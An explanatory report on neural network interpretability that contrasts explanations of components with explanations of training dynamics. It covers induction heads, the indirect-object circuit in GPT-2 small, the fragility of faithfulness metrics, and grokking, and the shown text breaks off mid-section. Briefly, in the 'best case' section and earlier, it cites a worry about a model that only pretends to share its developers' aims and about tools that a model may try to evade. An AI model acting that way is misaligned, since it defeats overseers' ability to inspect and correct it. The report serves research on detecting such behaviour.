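# Explaining training dynamics versus explaining components in neural network interpretability

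## What kinds of claim does interpretability make about a model?

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that tries to explain what happens inside a neural network. It is needed because designers specify how a model learns but not what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues observe in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field. Nobody wrote down the procedure the network ends up following, so anyone who wants to know it has to examine the network.

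Interpretability results make quite different kinds of claims about a model. A researcher may report that one part of the model copies words from earlier in the text, that this part appeared abruptly near the start of training, or that the model contains nothing of a certain kind. These claims need different evidence, and readers can easily mistake one kind for another.

### The parts of a network

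A neural network is a calculation that turns an input, such as a passage of text, into an output, such as a prediction of the next word. The calculation depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights, which start out more or less random. Training adjusts the weights by a method called gradient descent. A program runs the network on examples, measures its errors with a single number called the loss, works out which direction of change in each weight would lower the loss, and changes the weight slightly in that direction. Training repeats this step many times. Engineers usually save copies of the weights along the way, called checkpoints. Each checkpoint is a complete working model, so researchers can study the network as it was early in training with much the same tools they use on the finished one.

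Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and keeps a list of numbers, a vector, for each position in the text. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer holds several attention heads and a block called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). An attention head moves information between positions. For each position it computes how much weight to give the positions before it, then adds in a weighted mix of information from those places. The MLP works on each position separately. Both add to the vector without erasing what was there, so that after layer $\ell$ the vector is, in the notation of Barez and colleagues slightly shortened,

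$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right),$$

where $h_0$ is the starting vector for the token and the formula leaves out a rescaling step. This running total is the residual stream. The sum is a large part of why researchers can talk about components at all: one head's contribution is a separate term, and one can ask what the model would do without it. (The answer is not plain subtraction, because later layers read the altered total and may respond to it differently.)

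A network's activations are the numbers it computes on a particular input, while its weights stay the same across inputs. A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that the model represents, often as a direction in the space of activations. Researchers look for directions because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out one identifiable computation. "Component" means any identifiable part of the model, whether a head, a neuron, a feature or a whole circuit.

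Researchers do much of their experimental work with two interventions, ablation and activation patching. In ablation, they remove or overwrite a component's output and observe how the model's behaviour changes. In activation patching, they replace a component's activation on one input with its activation on another. Suppose a model completes "The capital of Italy is" with "Rome" and the same sentence about France with "Paris". If a researcher copies one attention head's activation from the French run into the Italian run and the answer shifts towards "Paris", then that head carries some information about which country the sentence names. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) groups activation patching with several related methods that replace or disturb an internal state and measure the change in behaviour, and distinguishes them from methods that only observe.

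### Induction heads

The standard example for nearly everything in this area is the induction head, an attention head that, having seen token A followed by token B, predicts B when A appears again. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define it by two properties, which they test on a sequence of random tokens that repeats:

- Prefix matching: the head attends back to the token that came right after an earlier occurrence of the current one.
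- Copying: the head's output raises the model's score for the token it attends to.

Repeating a sequence of random tokens makes a good test because the model can't rely on familiar phrases. If it continues the second copy correctly, it must be using the first.

In small models the mechanism is a circuit of two heads in different layers. The earlier head records at each position which token came just before it. The later head, which is the induction head proper, can then search for a position where the recorded token matches the current one and copy the token at that position. An ordinary transformer needs at least two layers to do this because the preceding tokens must be recorded before the later head can search for a match.

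Olsson and colleagues compared a model's predictions on the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book just before and just after induction heads formed. The model got much better at predicting the last token of "The Dursleys", a phrase that occurs several times. It got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier instances of "Mrs".

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" defines an induction head by its behaviour, without mentioning the two-head circuit. The paper uses this definition because reading the mechanism off the weights becomes very hard in large models with MLPs, and it separately tries to show that heads which pass the behavioural test also match the mechanism known from small models. "Induction head" can therefore mean a head that behaves in a certain way or a head that has a certain mechanism, and searching for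 one may not find the same heads as searching for the other.

### Two distinctions

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, drew the two distinctions that organise this subject in a 2022 post, *A transparency and interpretability tech tree*. The post lists eight problems in the order he expects the field to be able to solve them.

Some interpretability claims describe what is in a trained network. Others are about the training run that produced it, and explain, in Hubinger's words, "when and why particular features of models emerge". "Features" has its everyday meaning here, and by "why" Hubinger means causes, such as properties of the data or the loss, that made the model turn out as it did.

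The other distinction is between claims about a chosen part of the model and claims about the whole. "What does attention head X do?" is about a part the researcher has already picked out, while "Does Y exist anywhere in the model?" is about the entire network, including parts nobody has examined yet.

The ingredients are older than the post. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) had already split transparency into three levels: the entire model, its individual components, and the training algorithm. But that is a single list, with training as one more item on it. Hubinger describes his tree as having two axes, one for training and one for how general the tools are, and the gain from this is that one can ask about the training of a part and about the training of the whole as separate questions. Crossed, and with induction heads as the subject, the two distinctions give four questions:

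| | The trained model | The training process |
|---|---|---|
| **A chosen component** | What does this head do? | When and why did this head form? |
| **The whole model** | Does any head, or any other part, do induction? | Did training ever produce an induction head, at any step? |

Four of Hubinger's eight problems correspond to these cells. Solving the other four requires tools that keep working when developers train against them or when the model is trying to evade them.

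Claims in the top left cell usually rest on ablation. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a clear example, in which language models predicted synthetic token sequences with the output of all their induction heads set to zero. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters (weights) fell to chance. A 3-billion-parameter model stayed above chance but did far worse than before. Zeroing an equal number of other heads, chosen at random, reduced accuracy little or not at all, so the drop was not merely the effect of disabling part of the network. The result concerns the induction heads as a group, on one task. A finer experiment would be needed to show what any single head contributes.

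The top right cell holds two questions: when a component forms during training, and why. Answering the first requires checkpoints and a way to score them. Olsson and colleagues scored the attention heads at successive checkpoints and found that induction heads form abruptly, roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens into training, in models with more than one layer. Hubinger uses this finding as his main example of understanding a training process. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) addressed the second question in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, using a minimal task and a modified transformer simple enough for proofs. They proved that training stays within a 19-dimensional subspace of the model's parameters, found by experiment that only three of those dimensions account for the induction head's emergence, and showed that the time until it emerges grows with the square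 of the input length. This is the kind of explanation Hubinger asks for, though of a much simpler system than the ones people use.

Interest in this cell has grown beyond safety research. *Position* (2026) argues that a science of AI must study training dynamics, and that it should let people predict a model's properties before a training run finishes, redirect a run that is heading toward an undesirable result, and design a procedure that reliably produces the properties they want. An account of the finished model alone would not obviously let them do any of these.

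For the claim in the bottom left cell, the scope of the search matters most. Scoring every attention head for prefix matching covers all the heads, and Olsson and colleagues found that none ever becomes an induction head in one-layer models. The architecture supports this result, because the two-step circuit cannot fit in one layer. The phrase "or any other part" is harder to justify. Olsson and colleagues point out that in models with MLPs, the ability to learn from earlier text could also come from interactions between MLPs and attention layers. A test that scores heads one at a time would miss these interactions.

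The bottom right cell is a separate claim because a model that has no induction head at the end of training may have had one earlier. Barez and colleagues review cases in which a mechanism changes its role during training, including induction heads that turn into heads of another type. They also review cases in which a learned ability arises and later gives way to a different solution while the loss is still falling. Saved checkpoints only sample the run, so they can miss a structure that appears and disappears between two of them. Olsson and colleagues had about 15 checkpoints for their large models.

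Hubinger thinks the cells depend on one another. He argues that understanding how a model changes requires first understanding it at some moment, so the right-hand column depends on the left. He also thinks whole-model claims probably require work on single components, partly because people who do not know what real understanding of one part looks like can easily fool themselves about the whole.

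### "Best case" and "worst case"

Hubinger calls an account of a chosen part "best-case" transparency and a claim about the entire model "worst-case" transparency. The names are unfortunate because in computer science the worst case is normally an input, such as the list that takes a sorting program longest or the prompt on which a chatbot behaves most badly. Hubinger's cases are parts of the model. The best case is the easiest part to explain, where he expects researchers to start, and the worst case is the hardest part they would have to explain to account for the whole model.

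Let $c$ be a part of the model, or a combination of parts, and let $P$ be a property, such as "does induction". A component explanation has the form $P(c)$, for one $c$ that the researcher has picked. A whole-model claim has the form $\exists c\,P(c)$, meaning that some $c$ has the property, or $\forall c\,\neg P(c)$, meaning that none does. The usual worst-case claim in computer science is about inputs instead of parts, and has the form $\forall x\,G(M(x))$, meaning that on every input $x$, the model $M$ gives an output that meets some standard $G$.

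Either kind of worst case can occur without the other. A model might pass every behavioural test yet contain a mechanism that no available test input activates, so the claim that the mechanism is absent would be false. Conversely, the model did worse on the input "Mrs Potter" because an induction head was working normally, so someone searching that network for a faulty part would not find one.

Hubinger's reason for caring about a model's parts still concerns its inputs. He worries most about structures that people would recognise if they saw them but cannot trigger, because nobody can produce the inputs that would reveal them. His main example is a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims. He makes a related complaint about a well-known paper on locating facts inside GPT models, which searches the network for where a piece of knowledge is stored, but only for knowledge that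 researchers can already draw out with a prompt.

He also says that best-case claims contain no quantifiers, the "for all" and "there exists" of the formulas above. That seems right for a model's parts but less so for its inputs. "This head does induction" usually means that it does so across some range of text, and a test on repeated random tokens covers only a narrow range. Olsson and colleagues found heads that pass this test and also match looser patterns, including pairs of phrases in different languages. An explanation of a single head can therefore fail on an unusual input, which makes "best-case" a poor name for this kind of claim.

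In the comments under the post, a reader made much the same complaint about the names and proposed "partial" and "comprehensive" interpretability instead. The reader also doubted the dependencies, expecting that progress on single parts would do little to solve the hard problems of comprehensive interpretability. Hubinger replied by welcoming disagreement in general and encouraging others to draw up their own trees, but did not address the names.

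"Partial" and "comprehensive" are clearer because they indicate how much of the model a claim covers. But "comprehensive" suggests that one must understand everything, when a claim about the whole model may concern a single property, such as whether any head does induction. This report therefore uses three plainer terms. A component explanation is an account of what one chosen part of a trained model does. A training explanation is an account of when and why a component or behaviour formed. A whole-model claim is a claim that something does or does not exist anywhere in the model, either in the finished network or at every stage of the training run that produced it.

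## What does an explanation of one component establish?

Researchers have re-examined one component explanation so often that it is a good case for asking how much such an explanation proves. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traces how GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification. A simple rule solves it: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice and output the other. Wang and colleagues claim that a small set of attention heads implements this rule.

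They generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and scored the model by its logit difference, the indirect object's logit minus the subject's. A logit is the raw score a model gives a possible next token before it turns scores into probabilities. Across 100,000 sentences the difference averaged 3.56, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John", and the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. However, the right name's probability averaged only 49%, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model in its own run of the task. The circuit explains why the model prefers one name over the other, but not why it expects a name at all.

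### Tracing the circuit

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output with a method they call path patching, which changes what one head sends directly to one destination and leaves its other effects alone. Each test pairs the original sentence with another from the same template that has three unrelated names, so that no name repeats and neither the rule nor the model has anything to go on. The procedure is:

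1. Run the model on both sentences and save the activations.
2. Run the original sentence again, giving the chosen head its output from the three-name sentence and freezing every other head at its original output. Record what the destination would now receive.
3. Run the original sentence once more, overwrite only the destination with the recorded value, and let everything after it respond.

A large fall in the logit difference means that the model was using the information on that path.

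Three heads in layers 9 and 10 produced large falls when the final output was the destination. On average, they placed 0.59 of their attention on the indirect object. To check whether these heads copy what they attend to, the researchers calculated what each would write if it attended entirely to a given name. That name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The researchers called the three heads Name Mover Heads and made their queries, the vectors used to compute where a head attends, the next destination. This identified four heads in layers 7 and 8, and another round identified the heads that detect the repetition. The finished circuit has 26 heads in seven classes.

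| Class | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Name Mover | 3 | Attend to the remaining name and raise its score |
| Negative Name Mover | 2 | Attend to names and lower their scores |
| S-Inhibition | 4 | Turn the Name Movers' attention away from the subject |
| Duplicate Token | 3 | Detect the repeated name and pass on where it first stood |
| Induction | 4 | Supply the same information by an induction mechanism |
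| Previous Token | 2 | Record the preceding token, which the induction heads need |
| Backup Name Mover | 8 | Take over the copying when the Name Movers are missing |

The S-Inhibition Heads pass on two signals, one about which name repeats and one about where it first stood. Wang and colleagues separated them by giving these heads outputs from sentences in which one signal or both had changed. The resulting logit difference was close to

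$$2.31\,s_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,s_{\text{tok}},$$

where $s_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for a reversed one, and $s_{\text{tok}}$ is 1, 0 or −1 for an original, random or reversed name signal. With both reversed the formula gives −3.30, and the measured value was −3.16. Position evidently matters more than the name itself.

Two of the four induction heads clearly pass the test on repeated random tokens that Olsson and colleagues use to define such heads. But in this circuit their output serves mainly as a pointer to the subject's first position, and other heads use this pointer to suppress the subject's name. Someone who correctly identified these as induction heads but knew nothing else about them would misunderstand what they contribute to this task.

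When Wang and colleagues ablated all three Name Movers at once, they were surprised that the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads, which they call Backup Name Movers, had begun to do the copying. They guess that the cause is dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of the network and so encourages redundancy, but they did not test this. Because other heads can compensate, a small effect from ablation is poor evidence that a component was inactive.

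### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To test the circuit as a whole, Wang and colleagues ran it without the other heads. They replaced each other head's output with its average over three-name sentences from the same template. They preferred this average to zero because later layers may depend on a head's usual output level, and zeroing it gave noisy results. If $M$ is the full model, $C$ the circuit, and $F$ the average logit difference that remains when only the named heads work normally, then their three criteria are:

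- Faithfulness: $|F(M)-F(C)|$ should be small.
- Completeness: $|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)|$ should be small for every subset $K$ of the circuit. Circuit and model should stay alike when both lose the same heads.
- Minimality: for every head $v$ in the circuit there should be some set $K$ of other circuit heads such that $|F(C\setminus(K\cup\{v\}))-F(C\setminus K)|$ is large. Each head should make a difference in at least one setting.

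The faithfulness gap was 0.46, or 13% of 3.56, so the circuit reproduces 87% of the average logit difference and leaves 13% unexplained.

The completeness criterion is meant to catch redundant mechanisms that a circuit leaves out. Suppose a model computes the answer by two separate routes, either of which is enough. A circuit containing only one route would be perfectly faithful, yet it would omit half of the mechanism. Removing that route from both the circuit and the model exposes the omission, because the model can still compute the answer while the circuit cannot. Wang and colleagues had too many subsets to test them all, so they sampled. Removing random subsets or whole classes of heads produced only small gaps between the circuit and the model. A greedy search that added heads one at a time to maximize the gap found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the whole effect under study.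 The sets it found mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers could not say what the circuit was missing.

A simpler circuit without the negative and backup heads had a faithfulness gap of 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's, even though tests on random subsets easily showed it to be incomplete. Choosing between the two circuits on faithfulness alone would therefore favor the worse explanation.

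Every head passed the minimality test, though some barely did. Restoring one of the induction heads raised the logit difference from 0.97 to 2.12 in its most favourable setting, while two of the backup heads each added 0.04.

All these figures were measured with the MLPs running as normal. Removing any single MLP after the first did little harm, but removing all of them after the first took the logit difference to −1.1, meaning the wrong name got a higher logit than the right one. The 87% therefore describes how well the attention heads work with a full set of MLPs that nobody has explained.

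The circuit led to a successful prediction. If the model works by detecting repetition, mentioning Mary a second time should lead to more wrong answers. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the rate of wrong answers from 0.7% to 23.4%, while an extra mention of John lowered it to 0.4%. This support differs in kind from an ablation score because it comes from inputs that were not used to find the circuit. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found such sentences without knowing the circuit, and that the S-Inhibition Heads also attend to the second "Mary", which their account does not cover.

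### What the faithfulness score depends on

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) re-tested this circuit and others with different ablation methods. An experimenter must choose, among other things, whether to replace a component's whole output (a node) or only what it sends to one destination (an edge), what to replace it with, and at which token positions. Miller et al. compared seven earlier papers and found that no two had made all the same choices.

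For the indirect-object circuit, ablating edges instead of nodes gave substantially higher scores. Ablating edges at the specified token positions, which is closest to what Wang and colleagues proposed, gave a median well over 100%, meaning that the logit difference in favor of the correct name was larger in the isolated circuit than in the full model. Scores were lower when the replacement activations came from individual three-name sentences instead of the average, or when ablation was applied at every position. Some combinations scored below zero. Taking the percentage for each sentence and then averaging gives substantially higher scores than averaging the logit differences first, as Wang and colleagues did.

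The average also hides wide variation between sentences. Miller and colleagues found that scores for the middle half of the sentences spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. A circuit that overshoots on some sentences and undershoots on others can have a good average without reproducing the model's behaviour on many of them.

Miller and colleagues conclude that the correct circuit depends on the ablation method, which is milder than concluding that the scores are arbitrary. Their example is a tiny transformer whose correct circuit they could work out because a tool called Tracr had compiled a known program into its weights. The program reports, at each position, the share of characters so far that are "x". One edge in the model carries only each token's position, which is the same for every input. Replacing the edge's activation with one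 from another input therefore changes nothing, and the edge doesn't count as part of the circuit. It does count under zero ablation, because replacing the activation with zero removes the position information and breaks the program. Earlier work had run three automated search methods with activations from other inputs but judged them against the zero-ablation circuit, and all three seemed to fall short. When Miller and colleagues used the same ablation for both the search and the reference circuit, all three methods recovered the circuit perfectly.

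The choice of ablation therefore helps define the task. Replacing the other heads' outputs with their averages over three-name sentences preserves the information that a name should come next, so the circuit only has to choose between two names. With zeros, the circuit would also have to determine that a name should come next. Neither method is wrong, but a percentage means little unless the reader knows which was used.

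This bears on how to read newer circuit work, most of which relies on automated search. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, looks for circuits that handle the distinction between living and non-living things in GPT-2 small and three newer models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. For each model it selects the smallest sufficient circuit with a faithfulness of at least 85%. That looks close to Wang and colleagues' 87%, but the formula is

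$$\frac{m_{\text{patched}}-m_{\text{corrupt}}}{m_{\text{clean}}-m_{\text{corrupt}}},$$

where $m$ is a logit difference, and the patched run starts from the altered sentence and receives the circuit's activations from the original one. As Miller and colleagues point out, restoring a signal in this way also lets it travel onward through connections outside the circuit. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* averages the ratio over individual sentence pairs as well, the order of calculation that gave higher figures for the indirect-object circuit. The two percentages are not comparable.

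A circuit's score can also change with the sentences used to find or test it. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) searched for circuits on variants of the indirect-object task, keeping 5% of GPT-2's connections. The search used edge attribution patching, which uses two forward runs and one backward run of the model to estimate the effect of patching each connection. A circuit found on two-person sentences scored 0.07 on those sentences and −0.62 on sentences with three people. Because this circuit scored poorly even on the sentences it was found on, its lower score on the others is weak evidence about how well a good circuit would transfer. A more informative result is that the circuit found on a variant labelled "letter" scored 0.42 on the two-person sentences, far better than the circuit found on them.

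Automated searches produce many candidate circuits, and researchers often choose between them by faithfulness. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) ran four search methods with 30 random seeds per task and compared circuits of the same size from the same method. The worse of two circuits sometimes had the higher faithfulness score, so choosing by score would have meant rejecting a better circuit that the search had already found. How often this happened depended on the intervention used for scoring, even though the circuits were the same. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, addresses this problem by scoring each circuit in six ways. These tests include whether a fresh sample of data yields the same circuit, whether the circuit holds up under several ways of altering the input, and how far it outperforms random circuits.

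### When a patch works for the wrong reason

Wang and colleagues assigned jobs to whole heads. Researchers often want something finer, such as the single direction in activation space that carries the position signal. They can test a candidate direction $\mathbf{v}$ (a vector of length 1) by changing an activation along that direction only. To patch from input $A$ into input $B$, they compute

$$\mathbf{a}_B^{\text{patched}} = \mathbf{a}_B + (\mathbf{v}^\top\mathbf{a}_A - \mathbf{v}^\top\mathbf{a}_B)\,\mathbf{v}.$$

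*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that the model can then behave as though its input were $A$ even if $\mathbf{v}$ is not where it stores the information.

A simple example is a network that outputs its input. It turns the input $x$ into three hidden values, $(x, 0, x)$, and computes its output as 0 times the first, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third. Only the third value carries the input to the output. The first varies with the input but is multiplied by 0, and the second is always 0, although changing it would change the output.

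Patching from input 5 into input 1 along the direction that mixes the first two values equally changes the hidden values from $(1,0,1)$ to $(3,2,1)$, and the output becomes $2\times 2+1=5$. Overwriting the stored number would give the same output, but here the third value, which the network uses, is still 1. The inputs differ along this direction only because of the disconnected first value, and patching in that difference activates the dormant second value.

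Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 small, in the MLP of layer 8, to which Wang and colleagues had attributed no significant role in the task. They used gradient descent to find the direction that, when patched, best made the model behave as if the two names had swapped places. They measured the share of the logit difference that a patch removes, where 100% means the model no longer prefers either name. Patching along the direction removed 46.7%. Patching the entire MLP activation instead increased the difference in favor of the right answer by 8%, so the direction appeared to carry a signal that the whole layer did not.

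The layer's shape explains this result. The MLP has 3,072 internal activations but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation space have no effect on anything later. Removing the part of the direction that lay in those dimensions reduced the effect from 46.7% to 13.5%. If the direction had carried the signal, removing a part with no influence should have changed little. A direction found by the same method in the residual stream passed this check, with its effect falling only from 140.7% to 127.5%.

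Makelov and colleagues raise an objection to their own small example. If one describes the three hidden values in rotated coordinates, the mixed direction becomes the "real" one and the others become the disconnected and dormant pair, so the distinction in that network depends partly on the choice of coordinates. The same change of coordinates is much harder to defend in GPT-2, because it would mix the activations of separate components, such as an MLP and the residual stream.

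The result also matters for work that locates facts in a model and then edits them. Other researchers had found that a small edit to one layer's weights can change a fact whether or not the fact seems to be stored there. Makelov and colleagues show that such edits are approximately equivalent to patches along one direction. An edit can therefore work by activating a dormant path, so its success is weak evidence about where the model stored the fact.

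### More than one valid explanation

Even when an explanation passes every test, other explanations may pass too. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such alternatives in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, a logical function that is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. XOR can be built from simpler operations in several ways. For example, "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A" are the same function with different intermediate steps. A mechanistic explanation is supposed to specify which steps the network takes.

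Méloux and colleagues used two strategies. In the first, they listed the network's sub-networks, kept those that compute XOR perfectly on their own, and looked for logic gates that match the neurons' activations. They found many perfect sub-networks and several valid interpretations of each. In the second, they started from a candidate algorithm and looked for groups of neurons that correspond to its intermediate variables. They tested each match by swapping activations between inputs and checking that the network and the algorithm always responded the same way. They tried only two candidate algorithms, and both matched the network perfectly, each in several places.

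These explanations conflict because they give different internal causes for the same behaviour by the same standard. It is unclear how far this result extends to large models. A network with six hidden neurons and four possible inputs puts few constraints on an explanation. A language model takes far more varied inputs, which might rule out many rival explanations, but it also has far more components from which to build them, and nobody can list all the alternatives. Méloux and colleagues discuss whether an explanation needs to be unique. Any explanation that helps predict or control a network may satisfy someone who wants only that, but finding out which steps the network really takes requires stricter criteria than these.

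### Features and attribution graphs

The features used to explain a model can be as uncertain as the explanation itself. Many researchers now look for features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to reconstruct a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a long list. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. With 131,000 candidate features for one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. They saw the same pattern in three language models and two datasets, though the older ReLU autoencoders were more stable than the newer TopK ones. They conclude that the list of features is a useful way to divide up the activations, but should not be treated as an inventory of the features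 the model truly uses. A feature that doesn't appear with every seed may still be real, and researchers can test it by intervening on it. But the claim that "the model has a feature for X" is weaker if another run of the same procedure might not have found that feature.

Anthropic's attribution graphs, which Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues introduced in 2025, build circuits from features of a similar kind. Barez and colleagues explain the method in their survey. The researchers first train a replacement for the model's MLPs, called a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from one layer and can write to that layer and all later ones. They then run a single prompt and draw a graph of the active features. The strength of the link from a source feature $s$ to a later target feature $t$ is, in slightly simplified notation,

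$$A_{s\to t}=\sum_{\ell_s\le \ell<\ell_t} z_s\;\mathbf{r}_t^{\top}J_\ell\,\mathbf{w}_s^{\ell}.$$

Here $z_s$ is the source's activation, $\mathbf{w}_s^{\ell}$ is the vector it writes at layer $\ell$, $J_\ell$ describes how that vector passes through the residual stream and attention heads to the target, and $\mathbf{r}_t$ is the direction the target reads.

A graph of features is easier to read than a circuit of heads, because a feature can often be described in a few words. But the graph describes the model less directly. The transcoder only approximates the MLPs, so a graph may cover only part of the mechanism, and people usually have to prune and group it before they can follow it. The calculation also holds attention patterns fixed, so it can show what passed through a head but not why the head attended where it did. In the indirect-object circuit, that would leave out a central step,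 since the S-Inhibition Heads act by changing where the Name Movers attend. Each graph is also about one prompt, whereas Wang and colleagues made a claim about a whole family of sentences.

### The form of the claim

Barez and colleagues propose judging all such work on five dimensions: whether the importance assigned to each part matches its measured effect, how much of the behaviour the parts account for, whether the result survives changes of seed, settings and wording, whether the parts are causally responsible, and whether people can use the explanation. For the last they suggest asking people to predict the model's behaviour on new inputs with and without it. Causal responsibility has two main measures. If $M_B$ is the model's average score on a behaviour,

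$$\text{necessity}=1-\frac{M_B(\text{part ablated})}{M_B(\text{full model})},\qquad \text{sufficiency}=\frac{M_B(\text{everything else ablated})}{M_B(\text{full model})}.$$

Sufficiency and necessity can differ widely. The 26-head circuit has a sufficiency of 0.87 by this formula, with the MLPs left running. The three Name Movers, which write the answer, have a necessity of only 0.05, because backup heads replace them. Barez and colleagues say that circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and that they typically explain 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour.

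They add a third measure, specificity, which is the part's effect on the target behaviour divided by the sum of its effects on that behaviour and a set of comparison behaviours. Specificity depends on the choice of comparison behaviours, and each one that the part affects lowers it. They acknowledge that the thresholds for success may lack a theoretical basis, and that testing all five dimensions may be impractical in large studies.

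A component explanation can therefore be checked only if it states which part it covers, on which inputs, under which intervention, and to what degree. "GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects with these 26 heads" omits most of this. Wang and colleagues showed that these 26 heads, at specified token positions, recover 87% of the average logit difference between the two names. They measured this on sentences from 15 templates, with the MLPs running normally and every other head's output replaced by its average over three-name sentences from the same template.

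## How can one tell when a feature or circuit forms in training?

To find out when a component formed, researchers repeat a test such as ablation on every saved checkpoint, since each test applies to only one fixed set of weights. They choose an indicator, a number that is low while the component is absent and high once it is present, and plot it beside the loss to see whether the model's overall performance changed at the same time.

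The loss alone is a poor guide because it averages over a huge number of predictions, so it shows only whether they are improving on average. Trott's *How a model got its weights* describes work by Tyler Chang and co-authors (2024), who compared transformers of about 124 million parameters with n-gram models. An n-gram model predicts a word purely from how often it has followed the preceding n − 1 words. The transformers' predictions most resembled word frequencies around step 1,000, and later came closest to the 2-gram, 3-gram, 4-gram and 5-gram models, in that order.

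### Scoring the attention heads

The simplest kind of indicator is a score for behaviour. Olsson and colleagues turned their prefix-matching test into one by taking the average share of a head's attention that goes to the token an induction head should attend to. They also measured how much the whole model gains from earlier text, with an in-context learning score,

$$L_{500}-L_{50},$$

where $L_i$ is the average loss on the $i$-th token of a passage. Subtracting removes most of what the model can do with only a little context. The more the model benefits from the extra 450 tokens, the further the score falls below zero.

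They did this for 34 transformers, each trained once, from one-layer models to a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters. In standard models with more than one layer, the gain from context was below 0.15 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of loss) before the change and about 0.4 nats after it. A gain of 0.4 nats makes the correct token roughly one and a half times as probable. Over 75% of the final gain appeared while the prefix-matching scores were rising, and the loss curve has a small bump in the same window.

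The spacing of the checkpoints limits how precisely this method can date the heads. The small models have 200 snapshots, about 50 million tokens apart. The change is listed in their model details at roughly 1 to 3 billion tokens, somewhat earlier than the 2.5 to 5 billion given for the models in general. The large models have 14 or 15 snapshots, each at twice the step number of the one before. For the four smaller models in that series, successive snapshots fall at about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, so only one lies between 2.5 and 5 billion. The small models' snapshots are close enough together to measure how sudden the change is, but in the large models the suddenness is closer to an extrapolation. Olsson and colleagues treat coincidences among 15 points in time as weaker evidence.

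The result was much the same when the score compared other token positions and when small models were trained only on books. According to the paper, the change also doesn't correspond to any scheduled change in the training settings. That is less clear for the small models, because their learning rate was still ramping up over the first 1.5 billion tokens, which overlaps with the start of the window in which the change occurs. But the one-layer models had the same schedule and showed no such change, so the schedule can't be the whole explanation.

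An attention score shows where a head attends, but not whether the model uses the result. Trott and a colleague therefore also used ablation when they studied how models in the Pythia family, which has public training checkpoints, distinguish meanings of words such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". The models' internal representations began to match human judgements of meaning at around step 1,000, or about 2 billion tokens. In the smallest model, with 14 million parameters, two heads in one layer began attending to the disambiguating word at about the same time. Ablating the heads they had singled out made no difference at early checkpoints but reduced performance at later ones, which shows when the model began to rely on those heads.

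The same work shows how a score can mislead. When Trott and his colleague varied the sentences, the heads in small models proved brittle, and some may have been attending only to the previous word. In "marinated lamb" the previous word is also the informative one, so a head that always attends one word back would still score high. Heads in larger models were more robust to the changes, but ablating them did less damage because several heads did overlapping work.

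### Working backwards from a known algorithm

If researchers know exactly how the finished network works, they can measure how much of that mechanism is present earlier in training. Nanda, Chan and colleagues did this in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) for a one-layer transformer that adds numbers modulo 113. In modular addition the numbers wrap round like hours on a clock, so 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained the network on 30% of all pairs and tested it on the rest. It quickly got every training example right while failing on the others. Its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data). This delayed generalisation is called grokking.

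The network turns addition into rotation. It represents a number $a$ by the sine and cosine of an angle $w_k a$, with $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, so adding two numbers becomes adding two angles. The attention and MLP layers combine the sines and cosines of the inputs using the school identity

$$\cos(x+y)=\cos x\,\cos y-\sin x\,\sin y$$

and its counterpart for the sine, with $w_k a$ in place of $x$ and $w_k b$ in place of $y$. The last layers then give each possible answer $c$ a logit close to

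$$\sum_{k}\alpha_k\cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big),$$

where $\alpha_k$ is a weight and $k$ takes the values 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

Every cosine in the sum reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the right answer. One frequency would be enough in principle, since 113 is prime and no wrong answer gives a cosine of exactly 1. But the margin would be tiny, because for any single frequency some wrong answer has a cosine of about 0.998. The closest wrong answers differ from one frequency to the next, so adding five cosines gives the right answer a much higher sum than any wrong answer.

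The formula accounts for 95% of the variance in the logits. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss considerably, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. Nanda and colleagues turned these two ablations into measures they could compute throughout training:

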